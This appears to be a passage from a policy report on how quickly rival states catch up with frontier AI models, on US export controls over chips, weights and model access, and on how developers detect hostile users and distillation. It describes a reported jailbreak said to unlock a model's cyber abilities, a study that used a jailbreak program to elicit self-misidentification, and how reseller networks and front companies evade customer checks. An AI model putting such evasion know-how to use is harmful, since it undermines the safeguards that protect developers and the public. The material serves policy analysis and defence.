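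The formula also gives the delay for a state that is short of chips. A state with a tenth of the original computing power has to wait log 10 / log *r* years, which is 1.3 years if *r* is 6, 2.1 years if it is 3 and almost four years if it is 1.8.

Real followers have been much quicker. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to its 150. It also slightly outscored Grok 4, with about one eighty-sixth of the computing power. Even if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computing power needed would have fallen by less than a factor of three between these releases.

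Some of the remaining difference may not be real, because Epoch's figures for both American models are speculative and Kimi may do better on tests than in use. Distillation may also explain some of it. Still, the comparison suggests that a follower can manage with much less computing power than the efficiency figures alone imply.

### Why a state's own lag may differ

A state may have more capable models than those its country has released publicly. Its army could get a company's model before the public does, or train it further on secret records. But American developers have unreleased models too, and public comparisons leave out many of these. Nobody outside the programmes knows which country gains more from keeping models secret.

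A rival also benefits from knowing that something can be done. Soviet leaders knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work, and their scientists, helped by spies, tested one four years later. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but announced what it could do and outlined how it finds flaws in software. The model ranks a program's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, many copies of it search the files at the same time, and a final check removes weak findings. Anyone deciding whether to fund a similar project now knows that it is likely to work.

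Other things could put a state further behind than the public lag suggests. It may lack the chips to run many copies of its model at once. A spy agency also needs a model that can work undetected on an unfamiliar, guarded network, and a Chinese model that matches Opus 4.6 in a test may do worse there.

Most countries could not build a model as good as GLM-5.3. But Iran or North Korea can download it on the day Zhipu releases the weights, so the public lag is a fair estimate of their delay. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, these countries would fall further behind, while China's lag would stay the same.

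### What the delay buys

A delay is most useful in cybersecurity, because a flaw fixed during the delay usually stays fixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A rival that gets a model as good as Mythos Preview a year later will find far fewer flaws in Firefox than it would have found in March 2026.

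Other programs besides Firefox benefited too. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending much more on finding flaws, so older models might have found some of these flaws for the same money.

However, a fix protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox fixes, built working exploits for eight of the flaws. It did the same for eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months because some users are slow to update.

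That precaution is becoming less effective. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can read a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A state can already do this with a model that anyone can download. The large number of fixes that Mythos made possible may have helped such attackers for a while by giving them more to study.

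The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly people install updates. Suppose a company takes two months to find and fix a flaw, and nearly all its users install the fix within another three. A six-month delay would protect them, but a four-month delay would leave many exposed. A browser that updates itself can easily meet that schedule, but a hostile state might care more about a power station, which can't meet it if it shuts down for maintenance only once a year.

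Defenders also have to keep their lead, because programmers constantly add new flaws. If defenders always have a model six months ahead of the attacker's, they can keep finding most flaws first. Repeated withholding can therefore be useful even though each model's advantage is temporary, as long as enough defenders get the better model.

Delay helps less against biological weapons. Nobody can patch the human body as they would software, and instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are just as useful a year later. Once a state has a model good enough to help, it doesn't matter that the United States has a better one. State weapons programmes also take years, so a six-month delay changes little unless the state has reason to hurry.

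A delay could still save lives if governments used it to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring or develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. But these take years, so a single delay of six months to a year would be too short for most of them.

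## What can export controls stop?

How soon a rival state catches up with American developers depends partly on how many advanced chips it can get, and the United States limits that supply through export controls. It has also tried to control the weights of advanced models and, for 18 days in June 2026, foreigners' use of two Anthropic models. Only the chip controls remain in force. They make it slower and more expensive for a state to train a large model or run a stolen one at scale, but no export control can recall weights that a developer has already published.

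### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as a blueprint.

An item control applies to products on a list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the entry and the destination. For example, Nvidia's best AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, so a seller needs a licence to send them to China even if the buyer is a hospital.

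End-use and end-user controls depend on what the buyer will do with the product or who the buyer is. They can cover products that are not on the control list, such as an ordinary computer for a Chinese military intelligence agency. They usually apply only if the exporter knows about the forbidden use or buyer, but being aware that either is highly probable counts as knowledge. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for specific exports, without public consultation. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule.

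A deemed export takes place inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has asylum.

The regulations generally do not apply to software and technology that someone has published without restricting further distribution, including model weights that a developer posts for anyone to download. Export controls also do not keep a model from the American military, since selling it to the Pentagon is not an export.

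### The control on model weights

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added an export control, ECCN 4E091, on the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, although companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries had a broad exemption.

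The entry did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the strongest published one. Exempting these weaker closed models made sense, since a foreign state would gain little from the weights of a model worse than one it could download. As open models improved, the entry would exempt more closed models.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, confirms that BIS removed 4E091 and a related provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

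If BIS had enforced the rule, it might have made theft a little harder. A developer would have needed permission to keep a copy of its weights in many foreign data centres, so thieves would have had fewer places to steal from. But a licence requirement does not stop a spy from breaking into a developer's network. The rule would not have affected distillation either, because a customer who collects a model's answers never receives its weights.

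The threshold would also have become less useful as training methods improved. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored Grok 4, took only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or one seventeenth of the threshold.

Without 4E091, the American control list has no separate entry for weights. A developer that sold them to a Chinese military intelligence agency would probably still break the end-user rules, but sending them to a company in Brazil may not require a licence. American developers still have a commercial reason to be careful with their weights, since a buyer could run the model without paying them again.

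### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government went much further on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

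Accounts of the reason differ. Mayer Brown, relying on public reports, writes that an American company had contacted senior officials about a jailbreak. The company said researchers could use it to reach the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less alarming method, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

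Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that would show who was right. But even by Anthropic's account, the supposed jailbreak was a request for ordinary defensive work, and such requests make cyber skills hard to filter.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the day the letter arrived because it could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans. A billing address or phone number shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

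Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

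Mayer Brown thought the public record supported the worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government could reply that spies would easily evade a narrower order by lying about who they are or opening accounts in a third country. That is a good practical argument, but section 744.22 is about particular countries, and a risk from Chinese intelligence is a weak reason to cut off a programmer in Canada.

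The government relaxed the order two weeks later. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

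That same day, OpenAI said it would comply with the administration's request to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. No export order required this, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as saying a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July through the API and Anthropic's other platforms.

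Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had to do for the first release. Lutnick justified the full withdrawal by citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that the government had lacked the power to act, so a new evaluation could bring the controls back. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

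### Is using a model an export?

A customer who uses Claude through the API never receives the model, and for years BIS treated such remote use as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown lists three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on and that remain on the BIS website. In one of them, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS explains that a provider of computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

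The government's best reply is that a model's answer can contain controlled technology. Emailing a controlled blueprint to Tehran is an export, and it should not matter whether an engineer or a model drew it. But this argument would justify controlling dangerous answers, not every use of the model. The argument would also be weaker for Fable 5, whose classifiers are designed to block such answers, than for Mythos 5.

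Mayer Brown also doubts that the model counts as technology under the regulations. To qualify, information must be required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name one in his letter. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but BIS has used that wording since at least 1996, long before large language models existed.

Congress has considered settling the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. WilmerHale notes that BIS pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. That request fits badly with how BIS has acted in 2026, although an agency may ask Congress for a power it already has to protect itself from lawsuits. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by mid-November. If Congress does not pass it before the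 current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A court might have answered the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its product. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to strike down the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

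Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and no court seems to have ruled on it. Courts usually dismiss a case when there is nothing left to strike down, though they can still rule if the government stopped voluntarily and might resume. The next developer to receive such an order will probably have no court decision to rely on. Anthropic did not sue over the order, although it was fighting the Pentagon in two courts at the time.

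Even with clear legal authority, a control on access would do little against a state willing to lie. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China before the order, but the GTG-1002 hackers used it anyway. In June, the order kept foreign spies from using Fable 5 only because nobody could use the model. A licence requirement gives developers another reason to check their customers, but it does not help them recognise an intelligence officer who uses an American front company.

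Export controls work better for a model like Mythos 5, whose short list of customers the developer and the government can check one by one. But the controls are likely to hurt allied governments more than a rival that hides its identity, because the allies use the model openly.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could place models with specified technical features in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. All developers would then know in advance which abilities concern the government.

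### Chips in foreign data centres

Controls on chips have lasted longer. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' purchases in other countries. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that the restrictions cover these purchases, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

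But a Chinese company could apparently still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop companies from China and other listed countries from using American chips remotely to train advanced models. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. The preamble gives military reasons, such as the use of models to develop weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", as an executive order now requires.

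The main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, although CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes them as being in the embargoed countries.

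The law also makes it hard for a seller to remain ignorant. A server company must obtain evidence that the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight adds that the rule can apply when a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company.

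A data centre operator that starts serving Chinese companies after its chips have arrived needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with importing the chips. Centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. The only exemption is for systems that do nothing but rank or recommend products and content, such as an online shop's.

National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. This rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting an unlimited number of chips in Virginia. However, American investigators can get a warrant to examine a data centre there, which they cannot do in Malaysia.

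WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to do all of this without the Remote Access Security Act, but the legal basis seems stronger than the one for the order against Anthropic. Shipping a chip to Malaysia is plainly an export, and BIS has long placed conditions on what buyers may do with exported goods. Under the regulations, changing how an item is used within a foreign country can also count as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move.

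BIS has a weaker case for applying its new view to the past. It now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable", and the advisory opinions gave the companies some reason to think renting was legal.

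The rule is also meant to stop diversion, in which a buyer in one country secretly passes chips to another. Exporters now need a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved companies. BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make chips they designed.

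American policy is stricter in some cases than in others. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) allows BIS to approve, case by case, the sale of some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, directly to China. Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed half of those to American customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users. The H200 counts as a controlled chip under the November rule, so a Chinese company could get a licence to buy H200s and still need another to rent them in Malaysia.

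Officials in the administration also seem to have disagreed about the November rule. BIS's announcement says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a dispute between departments. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report that Lutnick had tried to weaken restrictions on chip sales to China.

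### How much can a company train below the threshold?

The threshold is 12 million in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the American measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

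It takes 758 of these chips to exceed 12 million TPP. It takes only 223 of the newer B300s, which have about 54,000 TPP each according to National Law Review, and those fit in 28 eight-chip servers.

Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. If 758 chips achieve 40% of this speed, then in a year of about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds they perform

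758 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that stayed at the threshold would need about 53 years to do that much computation. The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer every year without a licence.

The same 758 chips could, however, train Kimi K2.5 in about seven months, based on Epoch's estimate that its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This excludes failed experiments, which can use more computing power than the final run. But a small, skilled company could plausibly train a model of that quality without exceeding the limit.

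The limit is much looser for running a model. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a data centre could rent 94 eight-chip H200 servers to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. Each server could run its own copy of a trillion-parameter model, and 94 copies would be plenty for a hacking unit using a stolen or open model. Other rules forbid exports to Chinese military and intelligence users even in small amounts, but the unit could rent the servers through a company that hides the connection.

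A company could also try to get round the limit by dividing its work among data centres. Spreading one large training run over several sites should not work, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Using unconnected data centres for separate jobs might work. For example, a developer could test training methods in one and generate training data in another, although it would eventually have to combine the results.

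The rule may therefore hinder the next generation of Chinese models more than models like those that already exist. It will also cover some large projects that were apparently legal when they began. Hindustan Times, again citing the New York Times, describes A201, a Malaysian data centre that is due to open in 2027 and supply a Chinese technology company, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers planned. Even at $1 million each, 28 B300 servers would cost only $28 million, so A201 will almost certainly be above the threshold.

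### Smuggling

All of these limits depend on companies obeying them or getting caught. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 B300 servers. Some of the others charged worked for Super Micro Computer, a large server manufacturer.

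With eight chips each, those servers would have a combined TPP of about 56 million, nearly five times the November threshold. The charges are unproven, but if they are accurate, people inside the supply chain, whom the government relies on to check customers, organised the smuggling.

The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. According to the official timeline in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing signs of diversion, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

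These steps may not have stopped the supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times found that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the ban. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments. If so, the department let the company buy more of the chips at issue while investigating it.

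CyberScoop mentions $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of which may have supplied China. Tom's Hardware refers to an earlier claim that about $2 billion worth of chips went to China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and the US government has not announced charges against it.

Even if the lower figure is right, a single smuggling network could have given China enough computing power to train Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips. If these were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could in about 290 days perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for training Grok 4.

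American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips they value at billions of dollars. Smugglers therefore risk prison, but the cases do not show what share of smuggling the authorities detect, because more cases could mean either more smuggling or better policing.

Smuggled chips are also more useful to a military than rented ones. An operator renting out chips in Malaysia can cancel the contract and may keep records, but nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server once it is in a Chinese army building. Buyers of smuggled chips pay more, get no normal repairs and cannot count on a steady supply. These difficulties matter much less to an agency that needs a few hundred chips than to a company that needs 100,000 for its next model.

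### Controls outside the United States

No international agreement fills the gap left by the American rule on weights. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, had no entry for language models or their weights in its 2025 lists. Members enforce the lists through their own laws, and China is not a member. Changes to the lists require every member's agreement, so Russia, which is a member, can block a new entry.

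The closest existing entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control list, added in 2013, covers hacking tools. It applies to software specially designed to create, control or deliver programs that get past a computer's defences, though members later exempted work on reporting and fixing flaws. A government might apply the entry to a model built only for attacks. It would be harder to apply to a general model like Claude, which was not specially designed for hacking, even if it is very good at hacking.

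The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation takes much of its control list from Wassenaar, and in 2025 that list also had no entry for models. The regulation treats sending software abroad electronically as an export, so the EU could control a French developer's weights if it added model weights to the list. Member states can already require a licence for an unlisted product that may go into a weapon in a country under an arms embargo, such as Russia. This could apply to a model that steers a drone, but probably not to one that summarises documents for officers.

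In 2020, China added personalised recommendation systems and certain interactive AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. Many observers saw this as a way to prevent a forced sale of TikTok's algorithm. The list does not clearly cover model weights, and Chinese developers have continued to publish theirs, so the government evidently does not want to use the list to stop them. If that changed, it could act quickly, because China's Export Control Law allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years.

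The best open models for cyber work now come from Chinese companies, so the Chinese government has an influence over open models that the US government lacks. A Chinese export control could stop Zhipu from publishing the next version of GLM, which American export law cannot do. Models that people have already downloaded would keep working.

Export controls therefore reach some routes and miss others completely:

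| Control | Status at the start of December 2026 | Routes it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| American control on closed weights, ECCN 4E091 | Never enforced; rescinded on 19 November 2026 | None now; it would have restricted agreements to send weights abroad and reduced the number of foreign copies open to theft |
| Licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | In force from 12 June 2026; withdrawn on 30 June | None now; it blocked agreements with foreign governments and extraction through the service |
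| American controls on chip sales to China | In force since 2022, with some sales possible under licence since January 2026 | Independent development, and large-scale use of stolen or open models; smuggling weakens them |
| Rule on foreign data centres, section 744.24 | In force since 19 November 2026; existing centres have until 17 February 2027 | The same routes when a company rents chips abroad, but only above 12 million TPP |
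| Licences for chips to Southeast Asian countries, Brazil and the UAE | In force since 19 November 2026 | Independent development that depends on diverted chips |
| Wassenaar and EU controls on hacking tools | In force | Agreements to supply specialised hacking software, but probably not general models |
| Chinese controls on AI technology | In force, but not used to stop open releases | Potentially open models, if China extended them to weights |
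| Any American control on published weights | None; published software and technology fall outside the regulations | None, so any state can download and adapt an open model |

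## What can monitoring detect?

A contract limit or export licence restrains a state only if someone can notice when the state breaks the terms. Developers are best placed to notice because they can examine every request to a model that runs on their servers. Researchers can sometimes show that one model was trained on another's answers, and American chip companies may soon have to show that their products stayed where they were sold. But outsiders can see very little once a state runs a model on its own machines, including those on the American government's classified networks.

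### What the developer sees

Identity checks happen before a customer uses the model. They compare a name, payment card or company registration with other records, so they work better against invented people and companies than against real front companies. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these categories most often. Wildeford and Bearman want developers to verify at least their high-volume customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

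A classifier may recognise exploit code, but it has little evidence of misuse when a request is harmless by itself. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many honest customers write such prompts. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

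Developers have to compare accounts to find such groups. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace these accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched similar metadata from another campaign with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

Other companies may hold the missing part of the evidence, because the resellers that supply fraudulent accounts spread their traffic over several companies' platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Anthropic shares technical indicators (traces that help others recognise the same group) with AI developers, cloud providers and government authorities.

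Detection helps more against hackers than against companies that copy a model through distillation. After detecting the GTG-1002 hackers, Anthropic could still warn their victims. It discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but could not take back the answers MiniMax had already collected.

### Why most alarms are false

Hostile accounts are rare, so even a very accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers. Suppose a service has 1 million accounts and hostile states control 100 of them. Suppose also that its detector catches 99% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 hostile accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be hostile.

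In general, if a share *p* of accounts is hostile, and the detector flags a share *s* of the hostile accounts and a share *f* of the honest ones, then the hostile share of the flagged accounts is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p*, so a short customer list makes monitoring much easier. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June 2026. If one of them had been hostile, *p* would have been 0.5% instead of 0.01%, and 83% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct.

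A developer with a million accounts needs another stage of review, because closing every flagged account would shut out ten honest customers for each hostile one. If human analysts confirmed 95% of the flagged hostile accounts and cleared 99% of the honest ones, the developer would close 94 hostile accounts and about 10 honest ones, so about 90% of the closures would be correct. Reviewing all 1,099 flagged accounts would take about 550 hours, at half an hour each.

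The analysts have to look at evidence that the detector did not use, or they will repeat its mistakes. For example, they could ask a penetration tester for the contract with the target network's owner.

Real detectors may be much worse than this one. Developers' threat reports describe only the state-linked users that the developers caught, such as GTG-1002 or the government-backed hackers whom Google found using Gemini, so they can't be used to calculate what share went undetected. Two companies could roughly estimate the total number of hostile groups by comparing lists of those they have found. If one has found 50 groups, the other has found 40, and 20 are on both lists, the total is about 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. But careless groups are more likely to be on both lists, so the true number would probably be higher.

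Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy. In the example, analysts would read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people, who might include lawyers and journalists. Identity checks can deter dissidents who have good reason to hide their names, and if a developer shares its suspicions with the police, a false alarm could harm a customer more than losing an account would. These harms seem worth accepting for high-volume accounts and advanced cyber functions, which few private individuals need, but they are harder to justify for everyone who uses a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

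### When a model says it is Claude

A developer that misses a distillation campaign can still look for signs of it in the resulting model. The simplest test is to ask the model who made it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this on eight models in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, using a jailbreak program that rewrote the questions until some models misidentified themselves. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often. Qwen-Max sometimes claimed to be Claude, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers.

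Answers in which a model identifies itself as another company's model are weak evidence of distillation, because text written by Claude and ChatGPT is common online and the model may have trained on it. The jailbreak prompts used to get these answers can also suggest them. DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as another company's model in about 25% of attempts, but in only 7% when Lee and colleagues excluded prompts that contained words about identity.

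The test can also miss real distillation. Microsoft deliberately trained its Phi-4 model on text from GPT models, but Phi-4 did not get the highest score. Its answers mostly gave Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer.

A model calling itself Claude also does not show which version of Claude it learned from. The Council on Foreign Relations counts Kimi K3's habit of calling itself Claude as an indicator of distillation, along with its similarities in language to Claude Fable 5. But China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) described Kimi introducing itself as Claude in March, three months before Anthropic released Fable 5. The habit is therefore weak evidence that Moonshot copied Fable 5 in particular.

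Similar writing is somewhat better evidence that one model was trained on another's answers. Lee and colleagues also had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each system's answers resembled GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, close to the 4.24 scored by an older version of GPT-4o, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 3.63. The rating rose when the researchers trained a small model on GPT-4o's answers. But two models may also write alike because they learned from the same websites or because both gave the correct answer.

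*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many tests of a model's origin have no proven limit on how often they identify the wrong model. A government that wants to punish a company for distillation needs a test with a known error rate.

### Watermarks that pass into a copy

A watermark can provide such a test. When a model could continue a sentence equally well with "overcast" or "grey", it normally picks one using a random number. Watermarking software replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Readers see nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long text match the calculated numbers.

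Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that this pattern can survive in a student model. They used a type of watermark that marks a quarter of all possible next tokens as "green", depending on the key and the two preceding tokens, and makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose them. A student that has never seen the watermark should choose green tokens 25% of the time. Over *N* tokens, the expected number is *N*/4, with a standard deviation of

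√(*N* × 0.25 × 0.75)

In one test, Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens. By chance, they would expect 56,250 of these to be green, with a standard deviation of about 205. An excess of about 880 would raise the green share only from 25% to 25.4%, but it would occur by chance only once in 100,000 tests. An increase that small can be detected in a large sample but not in a single answer.

The researchers fine-tuned the student, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers. With the student's weights, they could detect copying with this level of certainty when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. If they could only send the student questions, they needed about 10%. They did not have to know which of the teacher's answers the copier had used. Without a watermark, they found copying very hard to detect in this situation.

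Watermarks reveal distillation but do not make it less useful. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models trained on watermarked reasoning improved at mathematics about as much as those trained on unwatermarked reasoning.

A newer method from Meta, described in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), makes the watermark easier to find. It starts with answers from the suspect model and answers from the teacher, watermarked with the teacher's real key and with many decoy keys. The team then calculates how a small third model would have to change to produce each set of answers, and removes the changes that models without the watermark have in common. If the suspect's remaining changes resemble those for the real key more than those for any of 999 decoys, the chance of a false accusation is one in 1,000.

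Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models and compared their method with that of Sander and colleagues. The last column of the table assumes that 10 out of 100 suspect models are really copies:

| Preceding tokens the watermark depends on | Method | Copies detected | Share of accusations that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chang and colleagues | 79% | 99% |
| 1 | Sander and colleagues | 29% | 97% |
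| 3 | Chang and colleagues | 45% | 98% |
| 3 | Sander and colleagues | 1.3% | 59% |

An accusation that a model is a copy is much more likely to be correct than an alarm about an account, because copies would be far more common among suspect models than hostile users are among a million customers. But a model that tests negative may still be a copy, since even the better method missed more than half the copies in the harder setting. The student models also had at most 8.2 billion parameters and learned only mathematical reasoning, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a far larger model such as DeepSeek's R1.

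### The Treasury Secretary's claim

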